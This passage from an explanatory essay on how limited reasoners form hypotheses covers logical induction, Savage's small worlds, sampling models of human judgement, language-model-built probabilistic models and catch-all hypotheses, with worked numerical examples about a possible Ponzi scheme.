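| Consequences discovered later | In part | No |
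| New hypotheses | They can enter, without credit for old data | The list is fixed in advance |
| Relation to Solomonoff's ideal | A bound on the extra loss | Convergence in the limit |

Specialists can be added to Solomonoff's ideal by giving them half of the total weight and leaving the other half to complete programs, which predict every observation. Each program then has half the weight it would have had without the specialists, so the bound on the pool's excess loss relative to that program rises by exactly one bit. The pool also gains guarantees for all the specialists, which makes the change well worthwhile for a bounded reasoner with a limited list of programs.

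*Online Learning* uses sleeping experts to describe a growing list of experts, treating a new expert as one that has been asleep until now. Sleeping experts can also partly describe the discovery of a consequence. An expert based on the Ponzi hypothesis could sleep until the investor works out that deposits must grow by 20% a year, and then start forecasting the collapse. But waking up doesn't change an expert's weight, so one that woke when Einstein finished his calculation about Mercury would gain no weight for matching the old observations.

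Incomplete models have the same problem. The set of distributions in which Einstein's theory is true contains only those in which Mercury's perihelion moves as the theory implies, whether or not anybody has done the calculation. The method also assumes that the reasoner knows the boundaries of each set from the start. Both approaches let a hypothesis leave open what will happen, but neither gives the reasoner a credence about what the hypothesis implies.

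## Logical induction: credences set by competing traders

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a theory of credences about what follows from what. Its reasoner has a credence in every sentence of a formal language, including sentences about what a program will output, and revises these credences daily as a slow theorem prover produces results. A single rule about betting ensures that the reasoner has good credences for answers that look random, as in the Benford test, and that its credences agree with the probability axioms in the long run.

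### The betting rule

The reasoner's credence in a sentence is also the price of a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner with a credence of 0.75 must buy or sell such shares at 75 cents. The theorem prover's list of results grows over time, and everything that follows from the axioms eventually appears on it. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.

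A trader is a program that takes the day number and produces a rule for buying and selling, which can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The program must run in time polynomial in the day number.

Suppose the reasoner knows a fund's future deposits and withdrawals but hasn't done the sums. Let A be "the cash runs out in year six" and B be "the cash runs out in year seven". The price of A is 60 cents, and the price of "A or B" is only 50 cents. A trader sells one share of A and buys one share of "A or B", which leaves it with 10 cents in cash.

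| | Share of "A or B" | Share of A, sold | Cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Only B is true | +1.00 | 0 | +0.10 | +1.10 |
| Neither is true | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

The trader gains at least 10 cents in every case, and its program contains only the rule for "or", with nothing about funds. A more cautious version trades a number of shares equal to the gap in dollars, here a tenth of a share, and gains at least 1 cent. If the gap exceeded 1 cent on infinitely many days, even this version's total gain would grow without limit.

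Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares before any proof arrives by considering all the ways of marking each sentence true or false that respect "and", "or" and "not" and agree with the theorems published so far. These assignments correspond to Hacking's personally possible situations. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains have no upper limit but its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount, counting every day and every assignment still open on that day. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the reasoner.

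The limit on losses excludes traders who keep raising their stakes until they win. A trader can still profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose the axioms imply "A or B" but settle neither A nor B, and a trader pays 5 dollars for ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents. Once the prover publishes "A or B", those shares are worth at least 10 dollars under every remaining assignment of truth values.

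### How the algorithm finds the prices

An algorithm can compute prices that meet the criterion. It first needs a list of all the efficient traders, but no procedure can determine which programs always run in polynomial time. The algorithm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and a program that exceeds its limit makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains every efficient trader and no others.

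The algorithm then makes copies of each trader with loss limits of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy past its limit. It combines all the copies into one trader, giving the copy of trader k with a loss limit of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). Trader k joins on day k. The combined trader can lose at most 2 dollars, which is the sum of each copy's loss limit times its weight. If any trader on the list could exploit the reasoner, so could the combined trader, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

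The remaining step is to find prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Suppose it contains only two traders, who both trade shares in a single sentence. At a price of p dollars, the first buys 0.25 × (0.8 − p) shares and the second buys 0.125 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. At about 63 cents, the first buys about 0.04 shares and the second sells the same number, so the combined trader makes no net trade.

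When there are many sentences, a change in one price can affect the trades in all the others, so the proof uses L. E. J. Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Each point of the cube is a list of prices between 0 and 1. The function adds to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a point that doesn't move, the combined trader buys only shares that already cost 1 dollar and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain whichever sentences are true. The computer searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Its total gains therefore stay below 1 dollar, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the reasoner.

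Brouwer's theorem requires every trade to change continuously with the prices. This restriction matters for sentences about the prices themselves, such as the sentence χ, "today's price of χ is below 50 cents". Without the restriction, a trader could buy χ at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every other price, so there would be no price at which it did nothing. A continuous trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must do nothing at some price in between. For a series of such sentences, one for each day, the reasoner's credences approach 0.5.

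### What the criterion guarantees

A logical inductor is any sequence of credences that meets the criterion, whichever algorithm produces it. If the axioms are consistent, each credence approaches a limit, and the limits obey the laws of probability, because otherwise some trader could make unlimited profits. For example, if a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could keep buying low and selling high without ever holding more than one share. The limit is 1 for every theorem, 0 for every sentence that the axioms refute, and strictly between 0 and 1 for every sentence they leave open.

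Coherence in the limit is not very impressive by itself. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 already had it, and even a reasoner who gave every sentence a credence of 0 until its proof appeared would eventually be right about every theorem. More usefully, a logical inductor can become confident in theorems before their proofs appear. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of sentences, all of them theorems, then the inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a program prints 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but no general proof of this exists, and the only way to prove it for input n is to run the program for 10^n days. An efficient program can still write down the sentences "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2", so for large n the inductor is nearly certain of the nth sentence on day n.

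If the credences fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could exploit the reasoner by buying a share of the day's sentence whenever it cost less than 90 cents, then waiting for the proof before buying another. The trader would risk less than 90 cents at a time and gain more than 10 cents on each share. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this kind of learning to G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved claims kept turning out to be true. The credences in the three possible outputs also come to add up to 1 long before anyone can tell which output is correct.

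When sentences follow no usable pattern, a logical inductor's credences approach the frequency of true ones. The theorem applies if an efficient program can write down the sentences, the axioms settle each one, and the share of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that an efficient rule can make, even a rule that uses the reasoner's prices. The credence in the nth sentence on day n then approaches p. For the claim that a digit of pi has a particular value, this gives a credence of 0.1 only at extremely distant places. An efficient trader can compute the nth digit by day n, so a logical inductor must learn to get that digit right. The paper's example therefore uses places given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than a tower of exponents.

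Good credences can still look badly calibrated. Suppose one remote digit determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. A credence of 0.5 is right for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true sentences, at least 90% of all the sentences so far have been true. For this reason, the general calibration theorem guarantees only that, among sentences with a credence near 0.8, the share of true ones settles near 0.8 if it settles at all. The theorem about random-looking sequences has a stronger version that covers the blocks. It counts only selections spread out enough for earlier answers to become known before many later ones come up.

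### Whether a trader is a hypothesis

Richard Ngo argues that traders resemble scientific theories more closely than Solomonoff's programs do. The algorithm admits traders one by one, much as scientists have thought of only a few of the possible theories at any time. A trader doesn't have to bet on every sentence, just as a theory of the tides doesn't have to predict the price of wheat. Several traders can also be right at once, since they don't divide a fixed amount of credence among themselves. Unlike an awake specialist, the trader in the example forecasts neither A nor B and bets only on how they are related.

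Someone could turn "Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme" into a trader that buys "the fund fails within five years" at any price below 70 cents and never bets on the weather. (The theory also covers claims outside mathematics, because a record of observations can replace or supplement the theorem prover.) But the hypothesis doesn't determine the 70-cent limit or the number of shares to buy, so two investors with the same view of Bankman could write different traders. A trader can also make money without any view of the world, as the one that compared A with "A or B" did. Ngo expects the biggest gains to eventually go to traders whose models contain insights that the others lack. He would like a theorem showing that almost all the wealth ends up with traders that use a particular kind of strategy.

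A trader's wealth isn't a credence either, and Ngo points out that traders compete for wealth in a way that true theories do not. If a trader with a mostly true theory splits 100 dollars equally among 100 traders with slightly different versions of it, each version is still mostly true, but each trader has only 1 dollar. A trader also earns nothing by agreeing with an accurate price, but can get rich from a single correct disagreement with the market even if it is wrong about most things.

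A commenter on Ngo's essay added that the algorithm's budgets are arbitrary. A trader's weight depends on its place in the list, and the proof works for any order. A successful copy may risk more, but the algorithm doesn't enlarge its trades. For example, a copy with a loss limit of 1 dollar that has gained 4 dollars may risk up to 5. Failure doesn't eliminate a trader. Every trader has other copies with higher loss limits, so the algorithm must keep running even the worst traders.

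Traders also get no credit for evidence that came in before they joined. Solomonoff's method can test a new program on the whole record, but a new trader's past profits are harder to work out, because its bets would have changed the prices. Ngo suspects that one would have to rerun the whole market, and the other traders would need some way to know that the newcomer had already seen the answers. Scientists give a theory some credit for fitting old data, but less than for predicting new data. They also let a corrected theory keep much of the credit its predecessor earned. Ngo suggests that traders could pass wealth to one another or invest in one another, though he isn't sure this would improve the theory.

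These difficulties seem less serious if an ordinary hypothesis is a sentence rather than a trader. The sentence "Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme" then has a price, which is its credence. The traders supply the knowledge that connects it to other sentences. One trader might bet that Ponzi schemes fail when deposits stop growing, and another that swindlers avoid auditors, but neither needs to estimate whether Bankman runs a Ponzi scheme. Ngo's comparison still works well for general theories, such as the conservation of energy, that connect many particular claims.

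On this reading, however, someone has to express "Ponzi scheme" in the formal language. The algorithm treats basic sentences as meaningless labels and learns about them only from the prover or the record of observations. If no axiom or observation connects the label for "Ponzi scheme" to payments and promises, its price will never be informative. Recognising a fund in a program's output raised a similar problem of interpretation.

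### How long the guarantees take to arrive

All these theorems are about what happens eventually. Someone could set every credence to 0 on day 23, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because mistakes on finitely many days can't give a trader unlimited profits. So a reasoner who knows only that today's credences come from a logical inductor knows nothing about how good they are.

No computable rule can give, for every theorem and every threshold below 1, a day after which the credence in that theorem stays above the threshold. With such a rule, we could decide whether any sentence is a theorem of arithmetic, which no procedure can do. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a threshold that the credence fails to exceed on some day after the deadline. One search would always succeed, because a sentence without a proof has a limiting credence below 1.

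A logical inductor also has to use more time than its traders. If the prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could work out in advance whether that day's version of χ would cost less than 50 cents, and so whether it was true. The theorem about provable patterns would then require the price to approach 1 dollar on days when χ was true and 0 on days when it was false. This is impossible, because χ is true only when it costs less than 50 cents. Putnam's argument against computable prediction methods works in much the same way.

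The published algorithm is far slower than this argument requires. It finds prices by trying combinations, and 100 sentences priced in whole cents have about 10^200 of them. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical. It also has no way to prioritize questions, so someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct it to work on that. If the conjecture is true but has no proof, the credence in it never approaches 1, however many even numbers the algorithm checks. More generally, credences that a computer can approximate and that are coherent in the limit can't also approach certainty in every true universal claim as the instances accumulate.

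In a discussion on an AI alignment forum, a critic called Rob argued that the criterion is too weak to pick out good algorithms. He compared two ways to find where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method approaches the crossing quickly. Trying all the fractions in an arbitrary order also gets arbitrarily close eventually, but nobody would want to use it. He added that on any given day, only finitely many of the infinitely many traders have joined. If the algorithm stopped adding traders after some astronomically large number, it would lose its guarantees in the limit, but no price would be affected within anyone's lifetime.

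Vanessa Kosoy, who developed incomplete models, replied that some of this is unavoidable. If two hypotheses differ only in the distant future, no method can tell them apart before then, and ordinary Bayesian learning has the same limitation. If the algorithm stopped adding traders, those it had already included still couldn't exploit it. She also gave a bound on how much any one trader can win.

The algorithm described above gives a bound of this kind. The combined trader gains less than 1 dollar, and all the copies except one chosen copy together lose at most 2 dollars. If the chosen copy is of trader k with a loss limit of b dollars, it can therefore gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. Suppose a trader gains at least 10 cents whenever it buys an underpriced theorem and never risks as much as 1 dollar. If it is number 10 on the list, the reasoner can underprice the theorems it buys at most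 about 61,000 times. If it is number 100, the bound rises to about 8 × 10^31 times.

Like the convergence bound for Solomonoff's method, this limits the number of errors but not their timing. It resolves the complaint about missing rates for traders near the top of the list, but Rob's complaint about the order remains. In a list ordered by program length, a 20-bit program could be about the millionth and have a weight of around 2^(−1,000,000), compared with 2^(−20) in Solomonoff's method. Kosoy suggested weighting each time-limited trader by its program's length instead. This would be sensible, but the criterion doesn't require it, and the order affects every credence that a person would live to see.

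David Corfield also complained, in the comments on Yuan's post, that the theory had little to offer about why mathematicians come to believe a particular conjecture. He quoted John Morgan's account of how experts came to believe the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional shapes. William Thurston had proposed a broader conjecture that implied it and gave separate evidence for the broader one. Corfield thinks analogies between areas of mathematics are often just as important.

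Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked on the theory, replied that a logical inductor does learn from an analogy if an efficient program can list pairs of corresponding sentences that are usually both true or both false. Mike Shulman doubted that many real analogies can be put in this form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed. He added, though, that if an efficient program could bet using whatever procedure mathematicians follow when they make creative leaps, the prices would have to become at least as accurate as those leaps. That is a strong guarantee about the long run, but it doesn't describe the procedure, which Corfield wanted to understand.

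### From credences to decisions

An agent that acts on its credences faces a further problem, because its actions determine which bets can be settled. Suppose it can take 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and it is nearly certain that taking the 10 would end badly. It takes the 5, so nobody finds out what taking the 10 would have done, and traders who bet that it would be fine never collect their winnings. Scott Garrabrant showed that the order of the traders can trap an agent in this way.

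In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer published a theory of bounded inductive rationality that deals with decisions directly. Each hypothesis in their theory recommends an option and promises a reward. A rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. Oesterheld and his colleagues build such an agent with an auction in which hypotheses bid for the right to decide. If a hypothesis pays 0.8 and its recommendation earns a reward of only 0.5, its wealth falls by 0.3. The agent doesn't run hypotheses that have no wealth left, so wealth has a clearer role here than in logical induction.

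Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that these agents learn to value a lottery at its average reward, even if its outcome depends on a computation that looks random, such as a remote digit of pi. They also prove a result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against one another. An agent that keeps testing would eventually take the 10 dollars. But the theory covers agents that face decisions repeatedly and can survive their experiments. An investor who risks their life savings to test whether Bankman is honest may have no money left for a second test.

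In a 2026 research agenda, a researcher whom Ngo mentored instead interprets the trap as a preference: an agent that always takes the 5 dollars prefers to do so because of the order of its traders. This seems strained, since the agent avoids the 10 dollars only because of a false belief about what would follow if it took them. The researcher also proposes defining actions as events that happen because the agent believes they will, which a logical inductor could learn to recognise from its own record.

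The same researcher objects that the criterion is too demanding. For example, it requires a reasoner to learn the digits of pi one by one, when an intelligent person would just treat them as random. This demand is less odd than it sounds, because the traders have enough time to compute those digits. But requiring protection against every efficient trader makes the algorithm very hard to approximate, since leaving out even one could allow unlimited losses. The researcher proposes requiring protection only against traders that are simple by some measure, and listing the simplest first, but hasn't yet found a principled way to do this.

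### Logical induction and the six requirements

Logical induction meets the requirements of silence and overlap well, because a trader loses nothing by ignoring a sentence and compatible sentences don't compete for credence.

It also allows for the later discovery of consequences better than the other accounts do. The investor can have a credence of 0.3 that the fund needs deposits to grow by 20% a year, and revise it when they finish the calculation. Garber's sentence "T entails E" can have a price too, so the credence in Einstein's theory could rise when the entailment is discovered, even though no trader earns anything from old observations of Mercury. The criterion doesn't guarantee a rise, however, and Garrabrant and colleagues consider the case of old evidence interesting but unclear. They do prove that a logical inductor learns to trust its later credences. Conditional on its later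 credence in a sentence exceeding 0.95, its present credence in that sentence is at least about 0.95.

New traders keep joining, but they come from a fixed list, in an order that doesn't depend on the evidence. The theory fares worst on available computation, because each of its steps eventually finishes but takes too long to be practical.

Garrabrant and colleagues relate logical induction precisely to Solomonoff's ideal. They add an endless series of new symbols to the language, about which the axioms imply nothing, and use them to stand for the bits of an unknown sequence. The limiting credences, those reached after unlimited thought, then give every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that M gives it. Their total log loss on any sequence therefore exceeds that of Solomonoff's method by at most a fixed number of bits. The theorem sets no such bound for the credences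 a reasoner has on any particular day.

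## How limited reasoners come to have the hypotheses they have

Logical induction takes its traders from a fixed list, and Solomonoff's method starts with every program. People start with a few ideas and look for others when these fail. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, give the example of Johannes Kepler, who began with the common belief that planets move in circles and tried several other shapes before he settled on the ellipse. He didn't start with ellipses because he hadn't thought of them, not because he had weighed them against circles and found them improbable.

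### Savage's small worlds

In Leonard Savage's theory, set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), people should look before they leap. Taken to the extreme, this means listing every possible state of the world and choosing one plan for the rest of their lives. Savage thought this was ridiculous and said that nobody could even plan a picnic that way. In practice, people reason about what he called a small world, a simplified set of possibilities built for one decision.

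In his best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and is holding a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has only two states, good egg and rotten egg, and each choice has a definite result in each state. Breaking a rotten egg into the bowl, for example, ruins the other five.

Each result in a small world leaves further outcomes open. A six-egg omelette, for example, may please the guests or make them ill. Savage compared small worlds with a "grand world" that leaves nothing out, in which each of the cook's results is still uncertain. Ideally, the cook would make the same decision in both. Savage found it difficult to say how people arrive at a small world or what justifies using it, and thought the choice might always depend on judgement and experience.

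He also saw that a small world can mislead someone even if their preferences within it are consistent. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.5 in high inflation, which would halve what 100 dollars can buy. At today's prices, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if there is high inflation is worth 25 dollars to them, and a ticket that pays 100 dollars if there isn't is worth 50. In a small world where "100 dollars" is a single result with a fixed value, their credence in high inflation would seem to be 1/3, and nothing in that small world would reveal the mistake. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled by such cases, but admitted that he had no practical test for them.

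### Sampling a few hypotheses

Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman model how people pick out a few hypotheses from a huge number. In their model, a person moves from one hypothesis to another and judges each one's probability by how often they visit it. At each step a new candidate comes to mind. If the candidate is more probable than the current hypothesis, the person always moves to it. If it is less probable, they move with a chance equal to the candidate's probability divided by the current hypothesis's, and otherwise stay where they are. This method, called Markov chain Monte Carlo, never requires the sum over all hypotheses in Bayes' rule, because each step compares only two.

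Suppose an investor could explain Bernie Bankman's payments by a Ponzi scheme, skill or money laundering, with relative probabilities of 6, 3 and 1. From any explanation, each of the other two is equally likely to come to mind next. An investor who starts from the Ponzi scheme thinks of skill half the time and accepts it half of those times, so the chance of moving to skill is 1/4. An investor who starts from money laundering also thinks of skill half the time but always accepts it, so the chance is 1/2. After many steps, both spend 30% of their time on skill. After only a few steps, the investor who started from money laundering is more likely to judge that Bankman is honest.

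This explains why people's probability judgments can depend on how a possibility is described. "An object beginning with A" and "an armchair, an apple, an alarm clock or any other object beginning with A" describe the same possibility, so they should get the same credence. Psychologists call the second description unpacked. The model predicts that unpacking with typical examples will raise the judged probability, because the examples bring to mind likely cases that a person might have missed. Atypical examples should lower it, because a person who starts from an unlikely case easily moves on to alternatives outside the category.

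In the first experiment, 59 people learned that a scene contained an object such as a pillow. They had 20 seconds to judge, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was that the scene also contained an object beginning with a given letter. Each person answered nine such questions. Three questions gave no examples, three gave typical ones, and three gave atypical ones, such as an arch, an airplane and artichokes for the scene with the pillow. As predicted, the typical examples raised the estimates and the atypical ones lowered them.

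A second experiment, with 180 people, used the same examples with different scenes. A crosswalk is typical near a road and a coffee maker near a sink, so swapping the scenes should reverse the effects. Untypical examples again lowered the estimates in both kinds of scene, but typical examples didn't raise them.

The model also predicts that both effects will grow when people have less opportunity to think. In the third experiment, 62 people had only 5 seconds for each question and earned more for quick answers. In the fourth, 69 people had to remember three digits while they answered. Both effects appeared in each experiment, but neither kind of pressure clearly strengthened both. Faster answers were associated with a larger rise from typical examples but not a larger fall from untypical ones, while remembering digits increased the fall but not the rise.

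Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the number of samples by finding the value that best matched people's answers. It was 230 for the first two experiments, 170 under time pressure and 110 with the digits. The drop suggests that pressure reduces sampling, but it could partly reflect a change in the assumed number of hidden objects in the scene. They let that number vary too, and it fell from 6 to 3 and then to 2.

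### When one sample is enough

Other studies suggest that people use far fewer samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which people learned to sort objects into two categories. The proportion of people who put a new object in the first category matched the Bayesian forecast almost perfectly. But each person's answers looked as though they came from one or a few sorting rules, and different people used different rules. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had similarly argued that when people predict everyday quantities such as lifespans, the average over many people can look Bayesian even if each person remembers only a few cases.

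Vul and colleagues argue that using so few samples can be the best use of time. Suppose that one of two options is right with probability 0.7. An ideal reasoner always chooses it and is right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome and acts on it chooses that option 70% of the time, and so is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If all probabilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally common, the ideal reasoner is right 75% of the time on average, compared with 67% for the person with one sample and 50% for someone who guesses without any.

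But samples take time. In Vul and colleagues' example, a person has 100 seconds, each action takes 1 second, and each correct choice pays a dollar. Someone who guesses at random earns 50 dollars on average. If a sample also takes a second, someone who takes one per choice can make only 50 choices and would have to get every one right to earn as much, so the best number of samples is zero. The table gives the result if a sample takes a fifth of a second.

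| Samples per choice | Average chance of being right | Choices in 100 seconds | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 | $50.00 |
| 1 | 67% | 83.3 | $55.56 |
| 3 | 70% | 62.5 | $43.75 |
| 5 | 71% | 50 | $35.71 |

One sample is best, because the second and third together add only about three percentage points of accuracy and take up a quarter of the time. One is also best in this case if each wrong choice costs a dollar.

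The argument works for quick, repeated choices with small stakes. An investor making a single choice with $100,000 at stake gains about $3,300 on average by taking three samples instead of one, which easily justifies less than a second of thought. If people allocate their thinking sensibly, they should therefore take more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the estimated number of samples, both on logarithmic scales. This is evidence that people adjust in the right direction, but it doesn't show whether they adjust by the right amount.

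The calculation also assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the ideal reasoner's posterior. In the model of Dasgupta and her colleagues, successive hypotheses resemble each other, so it may take many steps to get the equivalent of one independent draw. Their 230 samples therefore can't be compared directly with Vul's single one.

Relying on a few samples is also dangerous when a rare outcome is disastrous. In Russian roulette, a player who imagines three outcomes has a 58% chance of never imagining the gun firing. Vul and colleagues suggest that people could sample high-stakes outcomes more often than their probability warrants. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea and proposes that people's tendency to dwell on memorable extremes may be a rational use of limited time. An investor who quickly thinks of fraud may therefore be right to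 do so even if fraud is rare, but shouldn't judge its probability by how quickly it came to mind.

### Small models built on demand

Sampling moves between hypotheses that somebody has already described. Dasgupta and colleagues' medical example has eight diseases, which give 256 possible combinations, and never requires a ninth. But people often have to decide what to think about before they can compare hypotheses. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people do this by building a small model for each question, with only the variables that seem relevant, and applying Bayesian reasoning to those variables.

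Their computer version uses a language model to build the small model. Suppose the question is who will win a canoe race, given the results of earlier races. The language model first translates the results and the question into code. It then adds background knowledge in ordinary sentences, such as "stronger athletes tend to row faster", and lists which variables depend on which. Finally, it writes a program that gives each athlete a random strength that stays the same across races and a random level of effort in each race.

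Running the program many times produces many imaginary tournaments. The computer discards those in which the wrong teams win the earlier races, and the rest show how likely each answer is. If a strong team lost one race, for example, then in most of the remaining tournaments it made little effort in that race, so the loss lowers the estimate of its strength only slightly.

The researchers tested this on stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story came with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or shooting accuracy in particular rounds, and who would win future matches. People gave five answers to each question to show how unsure they were. In the first experiment, 78 people read detailed descriptions of how the variables worked. In the second, 80 people read brief descriptions and had to fill in the connections themselves. In the third, 20 people invented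 new details, such as injuries, that would change their own predictions, and another 20 judged nine stories that contained these details.

In all three experiments, the small models matched people's answers better than the language model did on its own, whether it answered at once or reasoned in writing first. The distribution of the small models' answers was about as close to that of people's answers as the distributions for two halves of the participants were to each other. The language model was Llama 3.1, from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well a newer one would do on its own.

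Wong and colleagues also gave the language model example programs for the other two sports. These have much the same structure, with one lasting trait and one that varies from round to round. The third experiment is the hardest test, because nobody had chosen its new variables in advance, but it is also the smallest. People could give similar answers without having anything like a program in their heads.

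The proposal makes Savage's small worlds concrete but doesn't solve his difficulty. In theory, a reasoner chooses the model that best balances accuracy against the amount of computation required. In the computer version, the language model scores lists of variables for relevance, and the system accepts the first program that runs. If the list omits something important, the later steps won't reveal the omission. A model of Bankman's fund with variables for his skill and the state of the market, but none for his honesty, would still run.

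### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

A careful investor might add one more hypothesis to the list, "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call the catch-all. It makes the list complete, so the credences can add up to 1 without assuming that the truth is among the known options. Solomonoff's method doesn't need a catch-all as long as some program fits the world. In the unpacking experiments, "any other object beginning with A" is also a catch-all, but anyone with a dictionary can keep listing what it covers.

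An investor who includes "something I haven't thought of" among their hypotheses can't calculate its likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the data. They would have to average the likelihoods of all the missing hypotheses, weighted by their priors, and they can't do that without having thought of those hypotheses.

Suppose the investor assigns prior probabilities of 0.5 to Bankman being skilled, 0.3 to his being honest but lucky, and 0.2 to the catch-all. Bankman then pays out a steady 20% a year for five years. The investor thinks this had a probability of 0.2 if Bankman is skilled, since even good managers have uneven years, and 0.02 if he is lucky. Prior times likelihood is then 0.1 for skill and 0.006 for luck. For the catch-all it could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the credence that Bankman is skilled could be anything from 0.33 to 0.94. But skill is about 17 times as probable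 as luck whatever the catch-all's likelihood is.

In 2016 the philosophers Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn published an approach to this problem they call open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all a set of possible probabilities instead of a single one. When somebody proposes a new theory, the reasoner splits the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all. In one version, the unknown quantities remain in every calculation, which produces ranges like the one above. In another, the reasoner omits the catch-all and treats every credence as conditional on the theories proposed so far.

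The investor now thinks of a Ponzi scheme. They assign it 0.05 of the catch-all's 0.2 prior, and estimate a 0.6 probability that a Ponzi scheme would have made these payments for five years.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share among named hypotheses, before | Share among named hypotheses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Lucky | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
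| Ponzi scheme | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.030 | – | 0.22 |
| Something else | 0.15 | unknown | 0 to 0.15 | – | – |

The share for skill falls from 0.94 to 0.74 even though the investor has no new data. The old payments support the Ponzi hypothesis, whose share among the three named hypotheses would have been only 0.06 before those payments. If the investor keeps the catch-all in the calculation, the credence in a Ponzi scheme is between 0.10 and 0.22.

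Skill is still about 17 times more probable than luck. This seems right unless the new idea bears on the two old ones, as it sometimes does. Thinking about fraud might remind the investor that Bankman writes his own reports. A merely lucky manager could have smoothed his figures too, so the likelihood of 0.02 for luck was too low, and the ratio should change. Splitting the catch-all doesn't make this correction, so the investor has to work it out separately.

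The result also depends heavily on the prior of 0.05 that the investor gave the Ponzi scheme after seeing the payments. If they had given it the catch-all's whole 0.2, its share among the named hypotheses would be 0.53. Anyone could support a theory tailored to the data by giving it a large part of the catch-all's probability. The best safeguard is to base the prior on something other than the payments, such as how many funds of this kind have turned out to be frauds, but many new theories have no such record.

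Sunehag and Hutter (2013), in *Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, offer a different source for these priors. Their reasoner holds only a few theories explicitly. Its beliefs about all the others are implicit in the process that generates new ones. If this process produces theories in proportion to their priors, the reasoner can weight each theory it draws by its likelihood alone. Multiplying by the prior as well would count the prior twice, because theories with higher priors already come up more often.

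A process of this kind even gives some information about the catch-all. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method for estimating the chance that the next draw from a population will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws. If 100 draws produce eight theories that come up only once, the estimated chance that the next draw is new is about 8%. The method assumes independent draws, but people's successive ideas are often variations on one another. It also doesn't account for theories that the process can't produce. An astronomer who only combines circles could run out of new ideas and conclude that almost nothing was missing.

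### Good reasoning and human habit

The wording of a question about a pillow isn't evidence about what else is in the room, so people make a mistake when unpacking changes their answers. Dasgupta and her colleagues defend the method that produces this mistake, arguing that more accurate judgements would take more time and effort than they are worth. This is plausible, but their experiments don't establish it, because they estimate only how many samples people took and not how many they should have taken. Vul and colleagues do calculate how many people should take, but only for simple choices where the time and effort of sampling are known. So the experiments mainly describe human habits, although there is a reasonable case that some of these habits are good.

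Open-minded Bayesianism is an account of how people should make room for a new theory, whether or not anyone does it that way. It doesn't include a method for finding one. The other accounts don't fully explain where new ideas come from either. The sampler recombines known parts, and Wong and colleagues' system gets its variables from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

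Of the six requirements for a theory of ordinary hypotheses, small models do well on silence and overlap. A model of the fund needs no variable for the weather, and it can have separate variables for whether Bankman began honestly and whether he runs a Ponzi scheme now. Splitting a catch-all is less flexible because it uses a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses. A reasoner can fit all these methods to the available computation by stopping after a few samples or leaving out more variables. A reasoner can also add new hypotheses and give them credit for old data, though the rule that their priors should come from elsewhere is a weak safeguard.

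The relation to Solomonoff's ideal is only partly clear. With unlimited samples, the sampler's estimates approach the exact posterior, provided it can reach every hypothesis on its list. There is no similar guarantee for hypotheses that aren't on the list. Wong and colleagues assume that a good small model gives roughly the same answer as reasoning from everything a person knows, but don't prove a bound on the difference.

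These accounts are weakest on consequences that a reasoner discovers later. A small model of the fund may imply that deposits must grow by 20% a year, and the investor can find this out by running it. Until they do, the model doesn't give them a credence for that claim. If someone hands them a page of reasoning for the claim, they can't use any of these methods to decide how far to trust that reasoning.

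## Arguments as fallible evidence about consequences

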